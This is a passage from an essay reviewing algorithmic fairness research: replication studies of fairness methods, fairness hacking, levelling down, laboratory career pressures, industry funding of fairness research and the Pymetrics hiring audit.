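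The more elaborate methods did have some value. On three of the five Folktables tasks, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method, which had evidently found better risk scores. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) estimated the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness that any method could achieve on its test datasets. It found that leading methods were already close to that limit, which leaves later papers almost no room for improvement on those datasets.

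Hardt helped invent postprocessing, the method that performed best, which is a reason for caution. But Cruz had helped develop one of the methods it outperformed, and the two published their code. The study tested only five fairness methods rather than hundreds, partly because few have usable code. It covers only tabular data and equalised odds, so it cannot show that postprocessing is best for images or text. The result does, however, agree with a theorem in the 2016 paper that postprocessing a nearly optimal model gives a nearly optimal fair one. Cruz and Hardt suggest that later researchers overlooked this theorem.

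### Predictions that depend on the sample

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, examined how much individual predictions change when the training data change slightly. They trained 100 simple models on different samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 models predicted that one defendant would reoffend. They split evenly on another defendant, so the prediction for that person would depend on which model a court happened to use.

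The team measures this with self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B models make a prediction, B₀ of them saying no and B₁ saying yes, it is:

$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The value is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. For one common type of model trained on COMPAS, the value was below 0.7 for about half of the defendants and about 0.5 for nearly a quarter. A fairness metric can miss this disagreement entirely, because predictions may be equally arbitrary in both groups.

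Much of the unfairness that other researchers had tried to reduce nearly disappeared when Cooper and colleagues averaged results over many models and ten random splits of the data. Simple models trained on COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.7% of non-white defendants and 12.6% of white defendants who did not reoffend, an average gap of 2.1 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1.8. A one-point reduction in that gap, measured on a single split, would be smaller than the normal variation.

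The team also combined 101 models by vote and gave no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75, so at least 87 of the models had to agree. Error rates were then close to equal on almost all the tasks without any fairness method, though Adult was an exception. This partly reflects which people received no prediction. With the simplest version of the procedure, almost half of the COMPAS defendants could get no prediction, and someone would still have to decide their cases. But the 2.1-point gap came from models that gave everyone a prediction, so withholding predictions cannot fully explain the result.

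These results do not show that the COMPAS tool itself is fair. Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the same records, whereas ProPublica found a 21-point gap between black and white defendants in the tool's own scores. Models are also not close to fair on every benchmark. On the national Folktables income task, Cruz and Hardt's most accurate model had a 16-point gap in error rates between black and white people, and a 38-point gap across four racial groups.

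### Fairness hacking

Someone who tries several metrics and ways of grouping people can choose to report only the most convenient result. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, name this practice after p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They distinguish choosing which attributes to test with one metric from choosing between metrics.

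The first kind relies on chance. If an auditor tests a perfectly even-handed model on 20 unrelated attributes, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

Meding and Hagendorff tried this on a model that predicts how much health care Americans will use. The gap in equal opportunity between racial groups was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for testing all 134 attributes in the data, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. The correction prevents false alarms, but a company that wants to look fair could exploit it by testing a hundred irrelevant attributes along with race. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes before looking at the data,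 which would prevent both tricks.

Hacking between metrics doesn't depend on chance, because different metrics can give conflicting results for the same model. When Meding and Hagendorff applied 12 metrics to one model, eight indicated bias against black people and four indicated bias against white people. Friedler and colleagues found that many metrics rise and fall together, which limits the choice somewhat, but they also found two main families of metrics, and a hacker can switch between them. Meding and Hagendorff therefore want researchers to justify their choice of metric before the experiment, ideally in a publicly registered plan.

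Meding and Hagendorff show that fairness hacking is easy, but do not measure how often it happens. They suspect that its motives differ from those of p-hacking. A scientist needs a significant result to publish, whereas a developer may face commercial or social pressure to present a model as unbiased. Fairness hacking by a company is a form of fairwashing and is weak evidence about academic careers. But a researcher with a new method can also report results selectively, since the method will look better on some metrics and groups than on others.

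### When the metric becomes the target

A reported gain in fairness can hold up in every retest without helping anyone. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, argue that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to this problem because the same gap can have different causes, and an algorithm that closes the gap doesn't account for which cause applies.

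One of their examples is a model that detects a deadly disease less reliably in one group because the available data are less informative about its members. The unequal error rates are a useful warning in this case. But moving the model's cut-off only trades missed cases for false alarms, so equalising the rates may mean making the model perform worse for the other group.

Suppose the model finds 90% of the sick people in group A and 70% in group B, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both. A hospital could satisfy equalised odds by ignoring the model for a random quarter of group A and treating one in ten of those patients at random. The hospital would still treat 10% of the healthy people in each group, but it would now treat only 70% of the sick people in A, the same share as in B. For every 100 sick people in A, 20 more would go untreated, and nobody in B would gain.

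Some methods make a model equally accurate across groups by making it worse for the group it served better, which philosophers call levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness methods do this by default, and that researchers do not report what they would need to justify it. They propose minimum rates instead, such as requiring a model to detect at least 80% of sick patients in every group. A hospital whose model fell below that rate in one group could not comply by making detection worse in another. It would have to improve detection in the first group, perhaps by collecting better data, or accept more false alarms there.

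The levelling-down objection also affects how to read Cruz and Hardt's result. They note that postprocessing may have to randomise some decisions to achieve exact equality, although in one of their examples allowing a gap of five points makes this unnecessary. Postprocessing is the most accurate method at a given gap, but accuracy does not show whether the gap closed because one group's results improved or because another's got worse. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) has a more informative design, running each method 20 times on each of 32 tasks and examining selection and error rates separately for the privileged and unprivileged groups, with and without the method.

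Closing a gap is sometimes justified. In another example from Weerts and colleagues, supervisors give every member of one group lower appraisal scores than equally good colleagues, by roughly the same amount. A lower cut-off for that group corrects the error. The algorithm alone cannot distinguish this case from the medical one.

Equality between groups also doesn't guarantee fair treatment within them. In *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, Favier and Calders describe an employer who hires the five best men but picks five women at random. The employer hires equal numbers of men and women, but better-qualified women lose out. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimising some metrics produces this kind of selection even though nobody intends it. They still consider metrics necessary for describing a model. They advise estimating everyone's score well and then adjusting the cut-offs,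 the procedure that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's tests.

### The same faults elsewhere in machine learning

One would expect unreliable gains if conferences reward small improvements, but they also occur outside fairness research. Cruz and Hardt cite similar retests of search engines, image generators, recommendation systems and methods for measuring similarity, in which new methods often failed to beat simple or older ones.

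*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) compared leading models on ten benchmarks for language, images, audio and other data. It checked whether the model with the better average led by more than a negligible margin, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would keep its lead without up to a fifth of them. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. These checks need no new experiments, so computing costs cannot explain why researchers omit them.

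The retests therefore support the claim that machine learning researchers in general can publish improvements without showing that the gains are reliable. They do not show that fairness research is worse than the rest of the field, and they cannot separate the effect of incentives from that of habit, poor statistical training or inadequate software.

This evidence also counts in the field's favour, because nearly all of it comes from quantitative researchers, several of whom published it at the conferences that critics blame. Friedler and colleagues presented their comparison at FAT* in 2019, Cruz and Hardt's paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, and Oh's at ICML in 2026. Jon Kleinberg, who helped prove that risk scores cannot satisfy every fairness condition, later co-wrote *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, which says that such theorems about single models "seem to miss the point" because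 they overlook arbitrary predictions.

Research practice has been slow to change. In 2018, Friedler and colleagues asked researchers to prepare data consistently and report results from several random splits. Five years later, *FFB* found that inconsistent preparation and splits were still making comparisons between methods unfair. In 2026, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* reported that work on reducing bias in image generators had no standard benchmark, and that the code for some important methods was unavailable.

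## Careers, projects and daily work in fairness laboratories

Researchers who know about these faults still have to choose problems they can finish with the staff, money and time available. The head of a laboratory needs a new grant before the current one runs out, and a doctoral student needs papers to get a job. Both can work on fairness metrics for reasons that have little to do with what they think fairness is.

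### Doable problems and articulation work

A doable problem, in Joan Fujimura's sense, fits three levels of work. The experiment is the set of tasks that answers the question. The laboratory is where people do those tasks, with whatever staff, skills and equipment it has. The social world consists of everyone outside whose support the laboratory needs, such as funders, reviewers and the owners of data. The constraint paper and the welfare-office study, the two invented examples, need very different things at each level:

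| | Constraint paper | Welfare-office study |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Train classifiers on three public datasets | Watch caseworkers for six months and interview 30 of them |
| Laboratory | A computer and a supervisor who knows the method | A supervisor who can judge fieldwork, and a contract long enough to finish it |
| Social world | Reviewers who know the metrics | An agency that allows access, and reviewers who trust the method |

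Fitting the levels together takes articulation work, which includes planning, hiring, scheduling and changing the plan when something goes wrong. Sociologists distinguish it from production work, such as running experiments and analysing data. Spare resources and a clear division of labour reduce articulation work, and uncertainty increases it.

A student working on a fairness constraint has little to arrange, but a researcher studying a welfare office has to negotiate with the agency, promise confidentiality and fit interviews around caseworkers' shifts. If the agency withdraws permission after two months, the researcher may have to abandon the study.

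### Ten interviews with senior computer scientists

In 2022, Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten computer scientists by video, for 60 to 90 minutes each, about their work on fairness. They had approached twenty people through the directory of an EU-funded project on fair AI, and most of the ten were collaborators on that project. All ten had doctorates in computer science and had led at least one research project, and seven were full professors. They worked in Germany, Greece, the UK, the Netherlands, Italy and Belgium.

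The team also mapped 450 conference and workshop papers that the interviewees had published between 2009 and 2023, most of them at computer science venues. The mapping describes the interviewees' careers. It includes topics such as eye tracking and sentiment analysis, so it does not measure what fairness papers contain.

Ten established researchers from one European network cannot represent the field, and some of them were fairly new to fairness research. They were also explaining past decisions, and people tend to make such decisions sound more reasoned than they were. The team interviewed no social scientists, who might give different reasons why joint projects stall. The interviews are most useful for showing how particular pressures work.

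### From the first paper to the next grant

A project often starts with a paper. A British professor described getting interested in an area, writing "maybe like a first initial paper" and then getting funding. The paper shows a funder that the problem is doable. This order favours work that a laboratory can complete before the project is funded, such as a test on public data.

The grant then pays salaries. One German professor called projects "just a funding tool", and the British professor valued fairness projects partly because they secured students' future positions. Another German professor described planning projects with people who were already there and needed something to work on. If they are all computer scientists, the project has to suit them. The same professor worried about how to make teams more diverse, which is difficult when the money has to keep existing staff employed.

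Projects typically last three to five years. Towards the end, researchers favour tasks that meet the project's stated objectives and are easier to set up, and they postpone or drop the rest, especially user studies. A senior researcher in Greece could not think of a project that had got as far as involving a real end user.

Three years may be too short for the welfare-office study, because the laboratory could need months to recruit someone and negotiate access before fieldwork begins. Its head also has to apply for the next grant well before the current one ends, preferably with new papers to show.

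Partner organisations provide data and practical problems as well as money, but they limit what researchers can do. An Italian professor working with a bank considered building separate models to predict default within six months, a year and other periods, but the bank's budget would not cover building and maintaining them all. *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Burke and Fiesler, 2025), based on interviews with 21 fairness experts from universities and industry, also describes business constraints that existing methods for evaluating fairness may overlook.

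Before about 2015, the interviewees recalled, most computer scientists had little interest in fairness, so these pressures do not explain why the first researchers took it up. One interviewee searched the web for "fair analytics" and found only a job fair. A Dutch professor spent several years persuading colleagues that the subject mattered. Early contributors presented it in a form that other computer scientists could recognise, training classifiers on biased data and showing which groups the results disadvantaged. One early paper has since received more than 4,000 citations.

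There are now more fairness papers than anyone can read. The Dutch professor complained that many newcomers "aim to publish rather than to do something useful". One of the German professors wanted more time to think about what research should achieve, but added, "I have to publish."

### Why metrics travel and fieldwork shrinks

Fujimura (1988) describes a "package" in cancer research that combined the oncogene theory of cancer with recombinant DNA techniques for testing it. Fahimi and colleagues see something similar in fairness research, where toolkits combine metrics, methods for reducing bias and instructions for using them.

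A student can calculate a metric on a public dataset, and a bank can then ask the laboratory to build the same metric into its credit model. The bank may later use the result to show a regulator that it meets a standard, though in 2022 this was still mostly an expectation, and the interviewees dealt with regulators mainly through their partners. The welfare-office researcher's transcripts cannot be reused in this way, because they are confidential and no company can install them in its software.

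Some interviewees did attempt social research, improvising in ways that sociologists of science call tinkering. The Dutch professor sent doctoral students to partner organisations for "short ethnographic studies". Ethnographers usually stay long enough to become very familiar with people's lives or work, but these students stayed for several days and had no formal training in the method. A researcher in Germany wanted to know how users perceived an algorithmic system, but recruiting users would have taken too much work, so colleagues stood in for them.

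A student who visits a welfare office for a few days can catch an obvious mistake, such as a score that appears on the screen only after the caseworker has decided. But a student who visits in a quiet week would report that caseworkers ignore the score, even if they rely on it in busier weeks. Colleagues are poor substitutes for claimants because they understand risk scores and have no benefits at stake.

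Lack of training may matter as much as lack of time. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites evidence that many computer scientists are unsure how to engage with ethical concerns because they have had little training or guidance.

### Choosing optimisation without believing in it

Four of the ten interviewees wanted fairness research to include more social research. One said the field should stop treating fairness as "just another machine learning problem" and return to basic questions, such as what it means for a dataset to record only two genders. Another had found that collaborations with social scientists happen only when senior researchers arrange them.

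A Belgian professor, also an early contributor, thought that computer scientists should ask computational and statistical questions and leave "political ones" alone. In this view, their main task is to make models accurate by dealing with distortions in the data. This division of labour works when the error is clear, as when a lender has wrongly recorded borrowers as defaulters. It is harder to maintain with arrest records, because researchers cannot estimate how far arrests misrepresent crime without studying how the police choose whom to arrest.

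A researcher may therefore choose optimisation because it fits the laboratory's staff, the project's end date and the partner's software, without believing that it captures fairness. If many researchers choose it for such reasons, critics cannot infer from a paper's formulas what its authors think fairness is. More criticism would also change little, because these researchers already accept much of it, though paying a sociologist's salary might change more. The interviews do not show how many researchers would work differently if they had the means, and the Belgian professor presumably would not.

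Fahimi and colleagues suggest writing user studies into the scope and timetable of a grant proposal and giving social researchers a larger role in the project. They also worry that computer science departments, which have more money and influence, may absorb social scientists' methods without sharing that money or influence.

Working with a sociologist also creates new articulation work. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how a system's results are distributed, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. The human-science articles emphasised history, structural inequality and power. The selection criteria exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because they specifically allowed critiques of engineers' approaches into the human-science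 group. Even so, two researchers with such different starting points would have to agree on what they were studying before dividing the work.

### Hiring, promotion and interdisciplinary work

Doctoral students have the most to lose from slow research. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports interviews with researchers who try to use AI for social benefit. One said that a student on such a project may spend months getting a system deployed, with no clear route to a paper, while other students publish about three papers a year. Another said that early in their career they had presented fieldwork as an "applications" section to improve a paper's chances of acceptance.

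Employers then compare these students' publication lists. In *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026) write that a new doctor in software engineering needs about ten good papers to get an academic interview. They describe a loop in which employers count papers, so researchers submit more. Everyone then has more reviewing to do and less time to judge quality, which makes counting more attractive. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American departments and laboratories, tried to break this loop by asking employers to judge people on three to five papers. Shaw and colleagues say this did not work because conferences, funders and university rankings still rewarded quantity.

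The association returned to the problem in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, where Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that interdisciplinary researchers still face disciplinary hurdles at tenure and promotion. Universities often require a national or international reputation in one discipline, but these researchers may be moderately well known in several. Amato and colleagues advise departments to document how they will judge such candidates and to count the kinds of output that other disciplines value.

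They also report that 33% of new assistant professors in computing in 2024 had completed a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018, partly because faculty jobs had become scarcer. Many researchers therefore spend more years in temporary posts before they can safely start a slow project.

Researchers in computer science and law face similar problems. According to *SoK* (2025), it is often harder to make a case for tenure in new and interdisciplinary fields, and many tenure-track scholars will have published in a leading venue of one parent discipline as well as in the field's own symposium. A fairness researcher who wants to satisfy both computer scientists and sociologists may also have to publish in both kinds of venue.

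In joint projects, computing researchers and their collaborators from other fields can each fail to respect the other's work. Jean-Charles (2024), in *CCC Catalyzing Interdisciplinary Computing Research Task Force Releases New CRA Best Practices*, reports on six roundtables with 40 computing experts. Pamela Wisniewski, a member of the task force, repeatedly heard that interdisciplinary research is harder than work in one discipline but that people often discount it as easier or less valuable. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), CRA asks universities to recognise computing researchers in joint projects as equal partners who are "not just technical implementers".

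All of this is testimony or professional advice. Hiring data give a more mixed picture. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, studied 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then became faculty members at American universities. They measured how widely each paper's references ranged across 144 disciplines:

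$$\text{interdisciplinarity}=1-\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}P_iP_j$$

Pᵢ is the share of references from discipline i, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between disciplines i and j, which is 1 when they are the same. A paper that cites only computer science scores 0. A paper with half its references to computer science and half to sociology scores 0.45 if the similarity between the two is 0.1. A researcher's score is the median for the papers they published around the time of their doctorate.

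In four broad fields, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 10.5% to 13.1% lower odds of a job at a top-5% university, after adjustment for factors such as publications and the rank of the doctoral university. Mathematics and computing, the fifth field, showed no such overall penalty. Graduates of top universities and people who stayed in their original field did face a penalty there, but for those who stayed, a 0.1 increase lowered the probability of a job at a top-10% university by less than one percentage point.

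This is evidence against the simple claim that computing departments punish interdisciplinary work, though it is weak evidence about fairness research in particular. The sample leaves out everyone who failed to get a faculty job or left academia. The measure relies on a classification of journals, while computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. The measure also cannot distinguish a student who spent six months in a welfare office from one who analysed genetic data.

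Slow research may also disappear because laboratories stop proposing it. Yue, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research*, argue that grant-funded laboratories increasingly train students as project staff and choose questions to fit conference deadlines. Their main example is action research, in which researchers work with an organisation on a practical problem, revising their solution as they go. A 2008 textbook chapter listed it among five major methods in software engineering, but they say, from observation rather than a count of papers, that it has almost vanished from the main conferences. Two years with a partner may produce nothing useful, and mining online data is safer.

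Project funding can also change what researchers study. In a survey of software engineering researchers, *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) found that 58% felt pressure to link their work to generative AI or collaborate with AI researchers. One respondent said that anyone who leaves generative AI out of a project proposal is "irrelevant". Researchers in fairness laboratories that need grants to keep their staff may feel the same pressure. The student with the constraint could adapt the method to language models fairly quickly, while the welfare-office researcher might have to negotiate access to another office and start again.

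## Who pays for fairness research

Researchers who work on fairness constraints and those who do research in welfare offices both depend on grants, usually from governments, foundations or companies. Technology companies sell many of the systems that fairness researchers study, so critics ask whether funding from these companies affects the researchers' choices.

A funder can shape a field without asking anyone to change a result. A company that receives 50 proposals and funds the ten most useful to it has no need to interfere with those ten. The company decides who may examine its code and data, and on what terms. Researchers may have worked for the company or hope to work there later. A company can also influence which subjects people discuss by sponsoring a conference and lending staff to organise it.

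If industry money favours metrics, it most plausibly does so through the choice of projects. A company could build the student's constraint into a product next year, while the welfare-office study might show that the office needs more caseworkers and no product.

### How common industry ties are

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the tenure-track research faculty in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. It used personal websites and CVs to identify those who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It also recorded a broader category of financial ties, which added company funding for doctoral or postdoctoral work and past employment, including internships. The AI ethics group consists of faculty who had published at least one paper on the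 ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

| | All computer science faculty | Faculty working on AI | Faculty with an AI ethics paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 267 | 135 | 49 |
| Direct funding, as a share of those with known funding | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Direct funding, as a share of everyone | 29% | 36% | 39% |
| Any financial tie, as a share of those with known ties | 84% | 88% | 97% |
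| Any financial tie, as a share of everyone | 47% | 56% | 65% |

Many professors published too little about their funding to be classified. Among the 49 people with an AI ethics paper, 19 had received direct funding, 14 had not and 16 could not be classified. If the published CVs are complete, the true share who received direct funding is between 39% and 71%.

Direct industry funding was as common among professors who wrote about ethics as among AI professors in general, at 58% of known cases in both groups. Companies evidently fund a lot of AI research, but these figures don't suggest that they single out ethics. The gap in the broader category, 97% against 88%, is hard to interpret because the ethics group had only 33 people and the category counts even an internship from 20 years ago. Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that four elite departments cannot represent all academics.

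Companies are prominent at conferences too. Abdalla and Abdalla found that all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of the 14 companies. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Google had sponsored all three FAccT conferences held by 2020, and Microsoft and Facebook had each sponsored two. The sponsors have also included charities such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) report in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that at least nine members of FAccT's steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation in 2022.

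Birhane and colleagues, who studied the values in 100 highly cited machine learning papers, also recorded who wrote and funded them. Each figure below is a share of the papers from those two years:

| | 2008 and 2009 | 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author at a company | 24% | 55% |
| At least one author at a large technology company | 13% | 47% |
| Any corporate tie, through authors or funding | 45% | 79% |
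| Any tie to a large technology company | 21% | 66% |

The paper's introduction describes the 66% in the last row as a share of the corporate presence, but its results section treats it as a share of papers. By 2018 and 2019, 81% of the papers had ties to universities, and almost as many had ties to companies.

Birhane and colleagues compare these figures with a count by Ahmed and Wahed, who found company authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019. Company authors are therefore especially common on the most cited papers. Like the study's other findings, these figures describe machine learning as a whole and do not show who pays for fairness papers.

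### The National Science Foundation and Amazon

In 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon started a joint programme on fairness in AI. Abdalla and Abdalla give its budget as $20 million, which the two partners agreed to split equally over three years. Individual grants could exceed $1 million. NSF chose the projects through its usual peer review, and Amazon had no part in the selection.

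That rule prevented Amazon from picking favourable projects, but it did not cover the call for proposals, which asked for computational research. The student could have applied with the constraint. The welfare-office researcher would probably have needed a computer scientist as a partner and a system to build. But the call's wording is weak evidence of Amazon's influence, because NSF's computing programmes mostly fund computational research anyway.

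The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected to the arrangement in *Nature* that May. In Benkler's view, NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process in return for a tiny part of the company's research budget, and was weakening public research as a counterweight to industry. Abdalla and Abdalla list the programme as one way technology companies responded to public criticism by spending money on ethics. Neither criticism depends on what the funded researchers found. Comparing the programme's grants with the fairness projects that NSF funded alone could show whether Amazon's involvement changed the research.

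### The Pymetrics audit

The company Pymetrics screened job applicants for large employers by having them play at least 12 short online games based on psychological experiments. It trained a model on the play of 50 to 100 of an employer's successful staff, and the model recommended applicants who played in a similar way. Before releasing a model, Pymetrics tested it on data from earlier players who had given their race and sex. To pass, the model had to recommend each group at a rate at least 80% as high as the rate for the group it recommended most, the threshold in US regulators' "four-fifths rule".

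In 2020, Pymetrics paid a team led by Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, to check whether its software did what the company claimed. The published contract between Northeastern University and Pymetrics set the price at $104,465, in three instalments. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, reported the results at FAccT in 2021. The audit covered five questions:

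- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to the seven categories of race and sex that regulators use?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could an employer supply misleading data and get a biased model past the test?
- Do safeguards stop Pymetrics staff from releasing a biased model, by accident or on purpose?
- Do any assumptions in the preparation of the data undermine the test?

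The auditors agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the metric or the categories. They also agreed not to examine combinations of categories, such as black women. According to the paper, Pymetrics was interested in such combinations but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that the regulations did not require. The auditors did not assess whether the games predict job performance, because as computer scientists they lacked the expertise. They also did not audit the yearly checks that Pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

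Pymetrics gave the team its source code, the working files from seven completed projects and the full data from one of them. The code applied the rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex. The auditors then acted as a dishonest employer and manipulated the data on existing staff. The software either corrected the bias or failed to produce a model that passed, so they never got a biased model through.

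The auditors found a weakness in Pymetrics's release process. The software did not stop an employee from uploading a model without testing it. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors also questioned how Pymetrics handled missing data. Some groups had more missing data than others, and Pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players, which might misrepresent a group that tended to play differently. When the auditors repeated the test using several more accurate ways to fill the gaps, the model still passed unless an employer accepted about the top fifth of applicants or fewer. They concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit, within the limits they had set out.

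### Criticism of the audit and the auditors' safeguards

Young and colleagues use the audit as their main example of research with a conflict of interest. Pymetrics paid for the audit and agreed to its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, and the last author, a position that often goes to the senior researcher, was the company's chief executive. Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Review was anonymous and FAccT did not yet require full funding disclosures at that stage, so the reviewers may not have known who had paid.

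The critics acknowledge that the published paper is open about all this, but they do not think openness makes research independent. They also object that the paper treats fairness in hiring, a contested idea, as compliance with one numerical rule, and they say Pymetrics used the paper to advertise its product as "independently audited". The company blog post they cite for this dates from May 2020, before the audit had finished, so it cannot show how Pymetrics used the paper. But HR Brew (2022) told readers in April of that year that they could find the peer-reviewed results on the company's website.

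The auditors had tried to guard against several of these problems. Pymetrics paid the university rather than the auditors personally, and Wilson and colleagues say that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings. They did not tell the company which tests they planned. Under the contract, Pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft, remove confidential information and start fixing any problems, but it could not edit the findings or prevent publication. The team also posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report on Northeastern University's public *Algorithm Audits* web page.

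They had considered working without pay, but feared that this would exploit graduate students and set a precedent that excluded auditors who could not afford to do the same.

Young and colleagues doubt that the paper would have appeared if the results had been bad for Pymetrics. The contract did allow the auditors to publish a negative report. But the auditors and Pymetrics decided to write the paper together only after the audit was over, and a company is unlikely to help write a paper about its own failure. The doubt is therefore reasonable about the joint paper, but less so about the audit itself.

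The auditors do not appear to have published a reply. Two months before the criticism came out, Wilson told HR Brew that the audit had tested the platform only for bias, not validity. That is consistent with the paper, which also describes the validity of the games as an open question.

### What happened to real applicants

Another team later obtained records of what the models had recommended for real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Taken together, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The rate for black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the models easily passed the four-fifths rule. Researchers from Pymetrics had found the same when they pooled the data this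 way.

US guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job separately. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Job 2 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 100 | 120 | 0.83 |

The vendor passes on its total, although the second job fails badly.

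Bommasani and colleagues found this pattern in the Pymetrics data. Of the 772 positions they could test for disparities affecting black applicants, 10.6% failed, even after a correction for the number of tests. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of 883 positions failed, and those positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the figures might change with complete data.

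These results do not show that the 2020 auditors made a mistake. They tested whether models passed when run on the company's own database of earlier players, who may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged this and considered the company's later checks on real applicants a reasonable remedy. They did not audit those checks, and the failures appeared among real applicants.

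Bommasani and colleagues also depended on the cooperation of Pymetrics, which supplied the data under an agreement that it could not edit, restrict or veto the research. In *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (*Fortune*), Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the researchers recognise their findings could discourage other vendors from sharing data. They therefore want independent researchers to have a legal right of access. Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

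The 2026 study is as quantitative as the audit and uses the same four-fifths rule. Its researchers had more independence and better data, and they chose a more revealing number, but which number to use was still their choice. Regulators, as well as sponsors, can narrow an audit. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and its guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data across positions and employers.

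### Google and control over publication

An employer has more direct power over research than a sponsor does. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Managers had told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Google said the paper overlooked relevant research and that the company had accepted Gebru's resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Young and colleagues describe the episode as an attempt to censor research critical of Google's business. The paper on language models appeared at FAccT in 2021.

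Abdalla and Abdalla cite a Reuters report on internal Google documents from the same period. Google had told some researchers to "strike a positive tone", and those working on certain topics had to consult its policy and public relations staff first.

The dispute with Google is much more direct evidence of interference than a list of grants. But Google was objecting to criticism of a technology it sells, and researchers can make such criticism with metrics as well as with interviews. The dispute shows that a company may try to stop a paper, but not that companies steer researchers toward formal methods.

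### Public money since 2025

Researchers who want to avoid industry money mostly have to turn to governments, and US government funding has become less reliable. In April 2025, NSF announced it was ending grants that did not match its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Within weeks it had terminated more than 1,000 grants. In June, a federal court ordered the government to restore grants to researchers at the University of California.

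NSF's announcement did not name algorithmic fairness, and the total covers every field the agency supports, so it does not show how much fairness research stopped. The announcement's wording may still affect what researchers propose. The student can describe the constraint as work on reliable classifiers without changing the mathematics, but a project on how a benefits office treats disabled or black claimants is harder to describe without the words that now attract attention.

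The federal government has also changed its position on the law behind many fairness metrics. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group, whether intentionally or not. The four-fifths rule is a test for disparate impact. In July, the government's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the national framework for managing AI risks. Employers still face private lawsuits and state laws, but they have less reason to fear a federal investigation, and therefore less reason to pay for research on how to pass the test.

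The European Union pays for fairness research and also creates demand for it through law. Fahimi and colleagues found the computer scientists they interviewed through an EU-funded project on fair AI. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Technical standards are supposed to spell out how to comply. These standards need requirements that companies can test and document, which gives researchers another reason to work on metrics.

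The same law could also create a market for fieldwork. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems and requires providers to account for people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. An agency that wanted to know whether its caseworkers really supervise a risk score would learn more from six months of observation in a welfare office than from adding another fairness constraint to the model.

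### From industry ties to formal methods

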